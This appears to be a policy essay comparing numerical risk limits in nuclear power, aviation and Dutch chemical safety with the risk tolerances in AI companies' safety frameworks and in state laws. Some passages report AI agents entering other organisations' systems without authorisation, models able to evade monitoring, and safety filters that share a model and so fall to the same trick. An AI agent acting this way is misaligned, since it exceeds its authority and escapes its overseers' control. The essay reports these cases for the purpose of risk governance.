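Such a developer needs goals it can visibly miss before anyone gets hurt. Because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, the research supports setting learning goals rather than goals for results. A company could ask a team to find ten new ways past its safeguards by March, and reward the team for what it finds. If the company instead asked for a quarter with no safeguard failures, the team could most easily meet the goal by no longer looking for failures.

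## How numerical risk limits have worked in other industries

A company can miss a limit on calculated risk before anyone gets hurt. Regulators have set such limits for reactors, aircraft and chemical plants since the 1960s. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on industrial and flood safety in the Netherlands, the Dutch government committed itself to this approach rather than "the false promise of absolute safety". A numerical limit can mislead people too, because the estimate that engineers compare with it may be wrong.

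### American nuclear safety goals

Until the mid-1970s, American officials licensed reactors without calculating how likely a disaster was. They assumed certain serious accidents would happen and required equipment that could cope with them. The government published its first full estimate of the likelihood of a disaster, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to state more clearly how safe a reactor had to be.

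The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the seven years of argument that followed. The agency's expert advisers proposed trial figures in 1980. The NRC then held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, tested a draft for two years, and adopted the final goals in August 1986.

The commissioners started from the principle that a reactor should add no significant risk to anyone's life. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the chance of dying in any other accident. For people within ten miles, the chance of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. The commissioners thought a share this small would give neighbors no special reason to worry, a judgment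 about what people would accept that engineers could not have derived.

If one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, 0.1 percent of that risk is one in 2 million. Taken literally, the goal would let reactors become more dangerous whenever the rate of deaths from other accidents rose. If drug overdoses doubled the national rate of accidental deaths, the limit would double too. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) reports that, in practice, people still use figures based on American death rates from the 1980s.

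Deaths are hard to calculate because they depend on the weather and on who lives nearby, so engineers mostly use two working figures. A reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and if it is, the containment building should have at most one chance in ten of failing. An industry group had proposed the same core damage figure in 1981, so that an accident like Three Mile Island would happen about once in several decades. A country with 300 reactors, all exactly at the limit, would average one case of core damage every 33 years.

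The NRC also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation. Its staff spent years trying to define "large" but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the goals for limiting deaths. AI companies and lawmakers who disagree about what counts as "catastrophic" have a similar problem.

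In 1990, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. An operator gets a license by following detailed rules, and the NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) instead describes the American core damage figure as something operators must show they meet. Travers, then the agency's senior manager, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) that the goals had mainly influenced how the NRC decides whether existing plants need upgrades.

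The NRC left out some dangers because it couldn't calculate them. Its 1983 draft excluded sabotage for this reason, and its advisers had no number for how well people run a plant. Deliberate misuse is one of the main worries about AI, so a limit on AI risk that excluded it would miss much of the danger.

### One in a billion flight hours

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces the best-known aviation limit to British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faulty aircraft systems caused 10 percent of them. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an airliner had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the risk:

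(1 / 1,000,000) × 0.1 / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

Each catastrophic failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, may therefore happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. The 10 percent and the 100 were rough assumptions, but the FAA has kept the limit because it considers the safety record of aircraft certified under it acceptable.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A type of failure exactly at the limit would have a 9 percent chance of happening at least once in that time. But if the aircraft had 100 possible types of failure, all at the limit, the fleet would average nine disasters over its lifetime.

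Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so manufacturers list the ways each system could fail, classify each failure by its effects, and calculate its probability from the failure rates of the parts. They support this analysis with ground, flight or simulator tests where necessary, and the FAA decides whether to accept it.

Besides requiring a low probability of catastrophe, the FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause one, and it restricts hidden faults, which can go unnoticed for many flights. In one of its worked examples, a fault with a 1 in 4 million chance per flight is catastrophic only if a hidden fault is already present, and the chance of that is 4 in 1,000. The combined probability is one in a billion, but the design still doesn't comply because the hidden fault exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000. This limit protects passengers if the manufacturer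 has badly underestimated the probability of the other fault.

The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. Manufacturers instead have to show that a crew could reasonably notice a problem and deal with it in time.

### British ceilings and the duty to go further

Britain combines fixed limits with a duty to keep reducing risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed this system for nuclear power, and its 1992 document divided risks into three regions, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other industries, after a public consultation that drew more than 150 responses, most of them favorable.

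In British nuclear regulation, an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The higher figure was roughly an ordinary Briton's chance of dying on the roads in the late 1980s.

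The ALARP test comes from the courts. After the side of an underground road collapsed and killed a coal miner, English judges ruled in 1949 that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE still bases its guidance on what the courts have required.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten workers. A new valve would halve that chance for 20 years. The expected number of deaths it would prevent is

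0.00005 × 10 × 20 = 0.01

If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £20,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the owner refuse to pay more than that. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than five times the benefit, the owner would have to buy the valve at any price up to £100,000. HSE sets no single multiplier, so companies and inspectors can disagree about how much the owner must spend.

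A nuclear operator shows compliance with a "safety case", a written argument that lists the hazards and explains why further reductions would cost too much. Inspectors judge each case separately. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* defends this flexibility because it lets the regulator set goals without prescribing how companies meet them. But the companies usually know more than the inspectors about what a safeguard would cost. Stanley, Nicholls and two other consultants also complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that people misuse the numerical limits.

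The duty to go further matters because operators can otherwise treat a limit as permission to stop improving. Under the NRC's 1983 draft, staff were to do no more cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives. A reactor just inside the limit could have stayed there even if a cheap repair would have made it ten times safer. Under ALARP, the owner of a plant in the middle region would have to make that repair.

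ALARP therefore already combines a fixed ceiling on risk with something like a zero aim's push to keep reducing it. It is less demanding than Vision Zero in one respect, because a company that has done everything reasonably practicable has met its duty, even if people still die. It can also be lenient towards old equipment. Bampton (2025) explains that HSE can't accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper, but that the owner of an existing plant may not have to add a safeguard that a new plant would need. An AI company could make the same argument for keeping an older model in use without the company's latest safeguards.

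### Dutch limits on large accidents

In the Netherlands many people live close to chemical plants, so the government uses risk limits to decide where builders can put houses. A plant may expose a person living nearby to at most a 1 in a million chance of death per year. Officials chose the figure to be about 1 percent of the risk of death that the safest age group, older children, already faced. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a university textbook, gives the formula for individual risk:

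IR = P(accident) × P(death, given the accident)

If a tank has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year, and the explosion would kill someone at a certain spot one time in ten, the yearly risk of death at that spot is 1 in a million. Planners can draw a line on a map through all the spots with that risk and keep houses outside it.

This limit is the same whether 10 people or 10,000 live just outside the line. Dutch officials therefore added a limit on group risk, the chance that one accident kills many people. For a fixed site such as a chemical plant, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people should be no higher than 0.001 / N².

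| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion years |

An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer. Officials therefore treat one accident with 100 deaths as worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each. They could argue that a large disaster overwhelms hospitals and can destroy a whole community. But dying in a larger accident is no worse for each victim, and money spent on preventing one huge accident might save more lives if spent on preventing many small ones.

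The consultancy Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* finds that national limits on the risk of accidents with multiple deaths differ by a factor of more than 100, and suggests that the Dutch limit may be too strict. Dutch councils could exceed that limit if they justified it publicly, but the limit on risk to any one person was binding for new housing. To show compliance, companies calculated their risks with software that the government prescribed, which made it harder to choose a method for its favorable results.

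The same formula tightens the limit with the square of the death toll, so if officials applied it to an event that killed a million people, the limit would be one in a quadrillion per year. No one could show that an AI system, or anything else people operate, was that safe, so for catastrophes on this scale the limit would in practice be a zero aim.

In *Better science does not make decisions easier* (2014), Ben Ale, a Dutch professor of risk, wrote that experts had become much better at estimating probabilities and damage after forty years of progress in the field. He pointed out that this did not settle which risks are acceptable.

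### How to calculate the risk of a meltdown

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a system will fail badly. They start with an event that could lead to disaster, then multiply its frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails.

Suppose, with invented figures, that storms cut off a reactor's outside electricity once every ten years. The reactor needs power to pump cooling water, so two diesel generators should start. Each fails one time in 50. If both fail, the operators have a few hours to restore power before the fuel overheats, and they fail one time in ten. The yearly frequency of core damage from storms is

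0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000004

or four in a million. The analysts then do the same for burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and everything else they can think of, and add up the results. Storms would use 4 percent of the NRC's working figure of one in 10,000.

If the containment building then fails one time in ten, the frequency of a release falls to four in 10 million per year. If a release kills a person living a mile away one time in 20, that person's yearly risk from storms is one in 50 million, far below the one in 2 million that the NRC's goal allows.

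Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 assumes that the generators fail independently, but they might share a fuel supply or stand in the same basement. If 5 percent of generator failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance that both fail rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and the frequency of core damage more than triples, to 14 in a million.

Shared causes of failure also affect which safety improvements are worth making. If the generators failed independently, adding a third would make a total loss of backup power 50 times less likely. But if the same flood would disable all three, adding the third would reduce the chance only from 0.0014 to 0.0010. Moving one of the existing generators uphill, out of the flood's reach, would reduce it more.

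### Meltdowns predicted and observed

The Reactor Safety Study estimated in 1975 that an American reactor would have a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Four years later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted, when American power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 450 years. If the estimate was right, the chance of a core melt that early was about 2 percent. That is reason to suspect the study underestimated the risk, but one accident can't prove it.

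Since then, the world's power reactors have accumulated about 20,000 years of operation. At a rate of one core damage accident per 10,000 years, we would expect about two accidents. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the expected number is two, three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time.

The comparison depends on what counts as one accident. Fukushima destroyed three reactor cores, so counting each core separately brings the total to five. Five or more accidents would have only about a 5 percent chance. Including partial meltdowns at some early reactors would raise the count further. Even with three accidents, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about one in 32,000 years to one in 2,300.

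The accident record gives strong reason to doubt that the world's reactors as a whole met a goal several countries use, a core damage frequency of one in 100,000 years. If the average reactor had just met that goal, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about one in 900. This is weak evidence about a new reactor, since Chernobyl had serious design flaws and operators have changed their plants after each disaster.

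### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle offers a clearer test because estimates of its risk differed so widely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger explosion, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Managers said about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers said closer to 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

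NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. By the time the program ended in 2011, it had lost two of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The probability of two or more losses in that many flights is 39 percent using the engineers' figure and about one in a million using the managers' figure.

The managers had too few flights to support their number. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a Shuttle, which by the 3/n rule excluded only risks above about 12 percent. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on some of those flights. Managers took the safe landings as evidence that the seals could tolerate the damage, but a seal failed on Challenger's last flight.

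NASA later used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been, and put the risk of disaster per flight at around 1 in 10 for the early missions and 1 in 90 for the last ones. If the early figure is right, even the engineers were too optimistic, and NASA had only an 8 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. The Shuttle became safer because engineers learned from two disasters, which they could not have done if the first had been irreversible.

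### How estimates go wrong

A limit gives a company a reason to produce an estimate just below it. Koessler and colleagues list artificially low estimates among the arguments against numerical limits for AI. In the invented reactor, an analyst could cut the estimated risk from storms by two-thirds by assuming that the operators fail one time in 30 instead of one in ten. Few outsiders could prove the assumption wrong. Unlike a roofer who knowingly hides a cut, an analyst can choose the favorable figure each time and still believe the total.

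Leaving out shared causes of failure can do even more damage. At Fukushima an earthquake cut off outside power, and then a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. The plant's designers had planned for a much smaller wave, so extra generators in the same low places gave little extra protection.

A wrong assumption can also exempt a danger from the limit. On the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a flight-control program called MCAS if it wrongly pushed the nose down. It therefore classified the failure as less than catastrophic, so neither the one-in-a-billion limit nor the ban on single catastrophic failures applied. The program relied on one sensor at a time. Bad sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. Congress then told the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failures and pilot response times, and the FAA's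 2024 guidance does so.

### What the calculations are good for

A risk assessment can identify weak points even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong. Before 1975, American regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks, stuck valves and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified this kind of accident, even if it underestimated how often one would happen.

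Critics can also test written estimates. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study concluded that it greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Feynman could likewise show that the NASA managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was absurd, which he could not have done if they had told him only that safety was their highest priority.

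Numbers also let people compare hazards, though the comparisons need care. Zamalloa-Chion lists limits from many industries. The United States and Japan limit the chance of reactor core damage to one in 10,000 per year, while France, Russia, Finland and Canada limit it to one in 100,000. American engineers design hospitals to have about a one in 10 million chance per year of sudden, widespread structural failure. That is 1,000 times lower than the American limit for core damage, but the difference doesn't measure how much Americans value the lives of patients and of people who live near reactors, because a damaged core may kill nobody if the containment building holds.

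The NRC's advisers admitted in 1987 that analysts have a "fundamental inability to accurately predict" risk, but argued that the agency's staff would still make better decisions with the goals and the assessments than without them. An AI developer could benefit in the same way. Suppose it relies on one program to block dangerous requests and another to catch any that get through. An assessment might show that both programs use the same underlying model, so a trick that gets past one will probably get past the other. The developer could fix that weakness even if nobody believed the assessment's estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

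## What AI developers and regulators have committed to

Regulators of nuclear reactors and aircraft set limits on how often a disaster may happen. The leading AI companies mostly describe the disasters they fear and the model abilities that could cause them, without saying what probability of disaster they would accept. Their executives tell the public that catastrophic risk is unacceptable.

### Altman's remarks and the New York hearing

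Sam Altman told Politico in October 2026 that he would not restrict access to AI to guarantee zero scams or zero major hacks, because he expects people to do far more good with it than harm. He said he would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*).

Vision Zero's designers similarly distinguished crashes from deaths, but they could count both. Altman did not say how severe a harm must be to qualify as a catastrophe, and the same AI ability can lead to lesser harms or catastrophic ones. A model that finds security flaws could help a thief rob one company or help an army shut down a power grid.

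The day after Politico published the interview, the New York City Council questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Council speaker Julie Menin asked each to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know the risk and didn't think it mattered whether it was 1, 10 or 20 percent. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable," she said, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). She added that companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control.

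Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) quotes her conclusion that none of the four companies could quantify the risk. When she asked about Altman's remark, the companies said risks of catastrophe weren't acceptable, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

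Dwyer's answer is a zero aim in the sense of a moral refusal. It also implies a limit below 1 percent, but one chance in 200 and one in a million would both meet that limit, and she didn't say what period it covers. Since she didn't know the current chance, she couldn't tell the council whether OpenAI was already running a risk she considers unacceptable.

In Dwyer's defense, Menin's question didn't specify a time period either, and a made-up figure, like the NASA managers' estimate for the Shuttle, could have been worse than no figure. But Dwyer could have given a more useful answer by explaining what evidence would make a case "extremely strong".

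### How five companies describe acceptable risk

That explanation should be in the companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risk. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared all twelve for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

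In conventional risk management, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyzes any risks (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). AI companies have mostly started with capability thresholds instead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two main thresholds. A model with "High" biological ability could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "Critical" ability could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for those models during development too, and it promises to halt development until it has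 specified those safeguards.

OpenAI therefore gives the size of the harm but not the probability it would accept. If safeguards cut the yearly chance of severe harm from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a reader of the framework couldn't tell whether that was enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same criticism, that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI's most numerical threshold, for AI that improves AI, measures the speed of research rather than the chance of a disaster. A model crosses it if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

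In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. In it, the company says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Yet five months later Dwyer had no figure to give, probably because OpenAI makes these estimates with "risk tiers", which describe what a model can do. In the top tier for loss of control, for example, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. Testers can place a model in a tier without producing a percentage. OpenAI allows for error by sometimes treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out.

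Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Under the May 2025 version, which Stelling and colleagues rated, the stronger safeguards should make attackers with realistic resources "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Because this goal is stated in words rather than numbers, one reader could take "highly unlikely" to mean a chance of one in 20 and another one in 10,000.

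Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define severe harm. It also declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, because it considered its thresholds for those models exploratory.

Meta was the most specific about what it wants to prevent. It listed outcomes such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, and an AI breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. But it promised only to reduce risk to "moderate levels", which it didn't define.

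xAI gave numbers for misuse. It was concerned with attacks that kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, using weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It set no equivalent for loss of control.

Two companies that both promise to prevent catastrophes could therefore disagree about whether one had happened. An attack that killed 500 people would count under xAI's definition but not under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, unless it also injured thousands or did enormous damage.

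The companies also decide for themselves whether they have met these standards. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and Anthropic gave the final say to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, need the FAA to accept their calculations.

### Independent ratings of risk tolerance

SaferAI's December 2025 ratings measure this vagueness. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the process. A company got 0 percent on a criterion it never mentioned, 10 percent for barely mentioning it, 50 percent for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each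 criterion, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |

Meta got the highest score on risk tolerance because it received 75 percent for describing unacceptable outcomes. It received 10 percent on whether it stated a tolerance as a probability and a severity, and no company scored higher. Meta earned that 10 percent by expressing hope that people would get better at quantifying risk. Almost no company described how it had chosen its tolerance or whether it had consulted anyone outside the company.

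Anthropic came first overall but scored below 10 percent on risk tolerance. It earned its points on other criteria, such as protecting employees who report violations and making one executive responsible for the policy. A high overall rank therefore doesn't mean that a company has said how much risk it will accept.

The ratings cover what companies wrote, not what they do. A company could score well for a precise limit that was far too lax, and a careful company could score badly because it publishes little. The scores also depend on judgment. Other raters, who count safety research and reports on individual models, place Google DeepMind above Meta. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that came third.

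Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and they call the result an aspirational benchmark. It is stricter than American nuclear practice in one respect, since the NRC doesn't use its safety goals as licensing requirements. But the NRC does publish those goals, so anyone can argue that they are too lax, which nobody can do in the same way with a phrase like "moderate levels". Readers can check the most important finding without making fine judgments about scores, by looking at whether a framework contains a probability.

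### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Several companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it:

marginal risk = total risk with the model − total risk without it

This is often reasonable. If anyone can already download a model that gives instructions for a weapon, keeping a similar model off the market protects few people. A company that held back alone might lose customers without making anyone safer.

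The difficulty is that the risk "without the model" includes every model that companies have already released. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that companies consider a new model acceptable if it raises this risk by no more than 10 percent. If every new model uses the full allowance, the yearly risk after n releases is

0.001 × 1.1^n

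After 24 releases, the risk is about one in 100, ten times the original one in 1,000, although every release passed the test. If the companies had compared the total risk with the original each time, the second release would have failed, because the total would have risen by 21 percent.

The rise in total risk could easily go unnoticed, because each company considers only the risk it adds to the existing level. The American nuclear safety goals can also loosen, but not because another reactor operator became careless.

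In its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed. However, OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards let through one dangerous request in 1,000 and a rival's let through one in 10. OpenAI could loosen its safeguards to let through one in 11 and still be more protective than the rival, though about 90 times as many dangerous requests would succeed as before. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI would decide whether that condition was met.

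The other companies had weaker conditions or none. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked them, because the added risk "attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind added a similar provision in the third version of its framework. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so once any company had released a model that could carry out a particular attack, the threshold would not cover later models that could do the same.

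The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies when their competitors are less careful. This is a real problem, but a moving baseline solves it only for the companies, because the public is still exposed to the total risk.

### How the commitments changed

A company can also raise the risk it accepts by rewriting its framework. Google DeepMind set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In the next version, it dropped the figure and compared the speed with "historical rates". xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, and published a final framework in August without those thresholds. Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded the level in the draft. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change,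 though xAI may have had a good reason for it.

Anthropic made the most consequential change. In its 2025 policy, it committed to pause training more capable models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if competitors didn't and, unlike xAI, published a long explanation. The change fits the logic of marginal risk, since a pause by one developer does less good if its rivals carry on. But the old promise was valuable to outsiders because it didn't depend on rivals, whose behavior Anthropic can't control.

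OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, defined catastrophic risk to include the "severe harm or death of many individuals". In 2025 OpenAI changed "many" to "thousands", which is more precise but could exclude events that the earlier wording covered.

OpenAI began a larger revision after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent. Another reason to hurry was that its new model, Astra, was close to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

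On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

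Crossing OpenAI's highest threshold, "Critical", therefore changed the conditions of release but didn't prevent it. This is consistent with the 2025 framework, which lets work continue once OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards and put them in place. The framework doesn't define "Critical" as a level of danger that OpenAI would never accept. Continuing the work may also reduce some risks. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, has begun to fix them.

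OpenAI has also moved towards the safety cases that British nuclear operators write. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyze than an aircraft or a reactor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring after release.

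Four outside organizations that study AI models, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, have agreed to assess OpenAI's safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is a real improvement on a company assessing itself. But if an assessor found that a monitoring program missed one attack in 50, somebody would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

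Written promises to pause were also a poor guide to which companies would pause. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which it said hurt it competitively. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, months after removing its promise. Both facts come from InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Removing the promise therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic stopped caring about safety. But when a company pauses at its own discretion, outsiders can't predict when it will do so again or judge when it should have paused.

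### What governments require

The European Union comes closest to requiring a risk tolerance. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across society. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which requires them to define measurable risk tiers, explain why they consider a given level of risk acceptable, leave a safety margin, and hold a model back if its risk is too high. METR (2025) wrote an example framework, based mainly on the Code, for an imaginary developer.

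The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets companies decide what level of risk is acceptable, so it sets neither a zero-risk aim nor a numerical limit. Companies can also define their risk tiers by model capabilities alone. A similar FAA rule would have each aircraft manufacturer choose and justify its own acceptable crash rate. Participation in the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

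California's 2025 law puts numbers only on the size of the harm. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI's governance framework uses similar figures, while another document the company uses sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

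California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. This could discourage precise commitments, because prosecutors could test a promise to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below one in 100,000 much more easily than a promise to keep it at "acceptable levels". Without a minimum standard for what a framework must contain, the companies that commit to the most may face the greatest risk of fines.

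New York came closer to prohibiting dangerous models. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have banned releasing any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or causing $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's transparency rules and definition of catastrophe. Even the original ban set no probability threshold, so courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, much as English judges did for the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard.

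Illinois's law adds audits. Auditors can be very useful when they have a clear standard to check, but a company with a vague framework could pass by following its own procedures. Anthropic's 2025 policy shows how this might happen, because it limited outside reviews to whether the company had followed the procedure, not whether the procedure had worked.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. The companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, a board committee and outside assessment of their safeguards. KSAT describes the accord as largely allowing the companies to police themselves. California has meanwhile sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a loss of control in 80 incidents, so a court may judge OpenAI's safeguards before any regulator has said how safe they must be.

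Company leaders have proposed stronger rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a regulator modeled on the FAA that could test models and block their release. In late 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, InfoCom reported on December 1. Before a model could pass each limit, its developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

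They suggest measuring ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in 10 chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model has a lower figure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published perplexity figures also come from its own private code, so outsiders can't verify them. Like other capability measures, perplexity doesn't measure who can use a model.

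## What AI incident reports and safety tests can count

AI developers have no equivalent of the recordable injury rate. People judge them instead by the incidents they report, how their models do in safety tests, and which danger thresholds their models haven't crossed. If a board or a regulator made one of these a target, developers would have the same reason as a construction firm to improve the figure without improving safety. The model under test can also affect the result, which is a problem that workplaces don't have.

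### The incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) got into other organizations' systems or used them in ways nobody had authorized.

| What happened | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organizations' systems during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30 |
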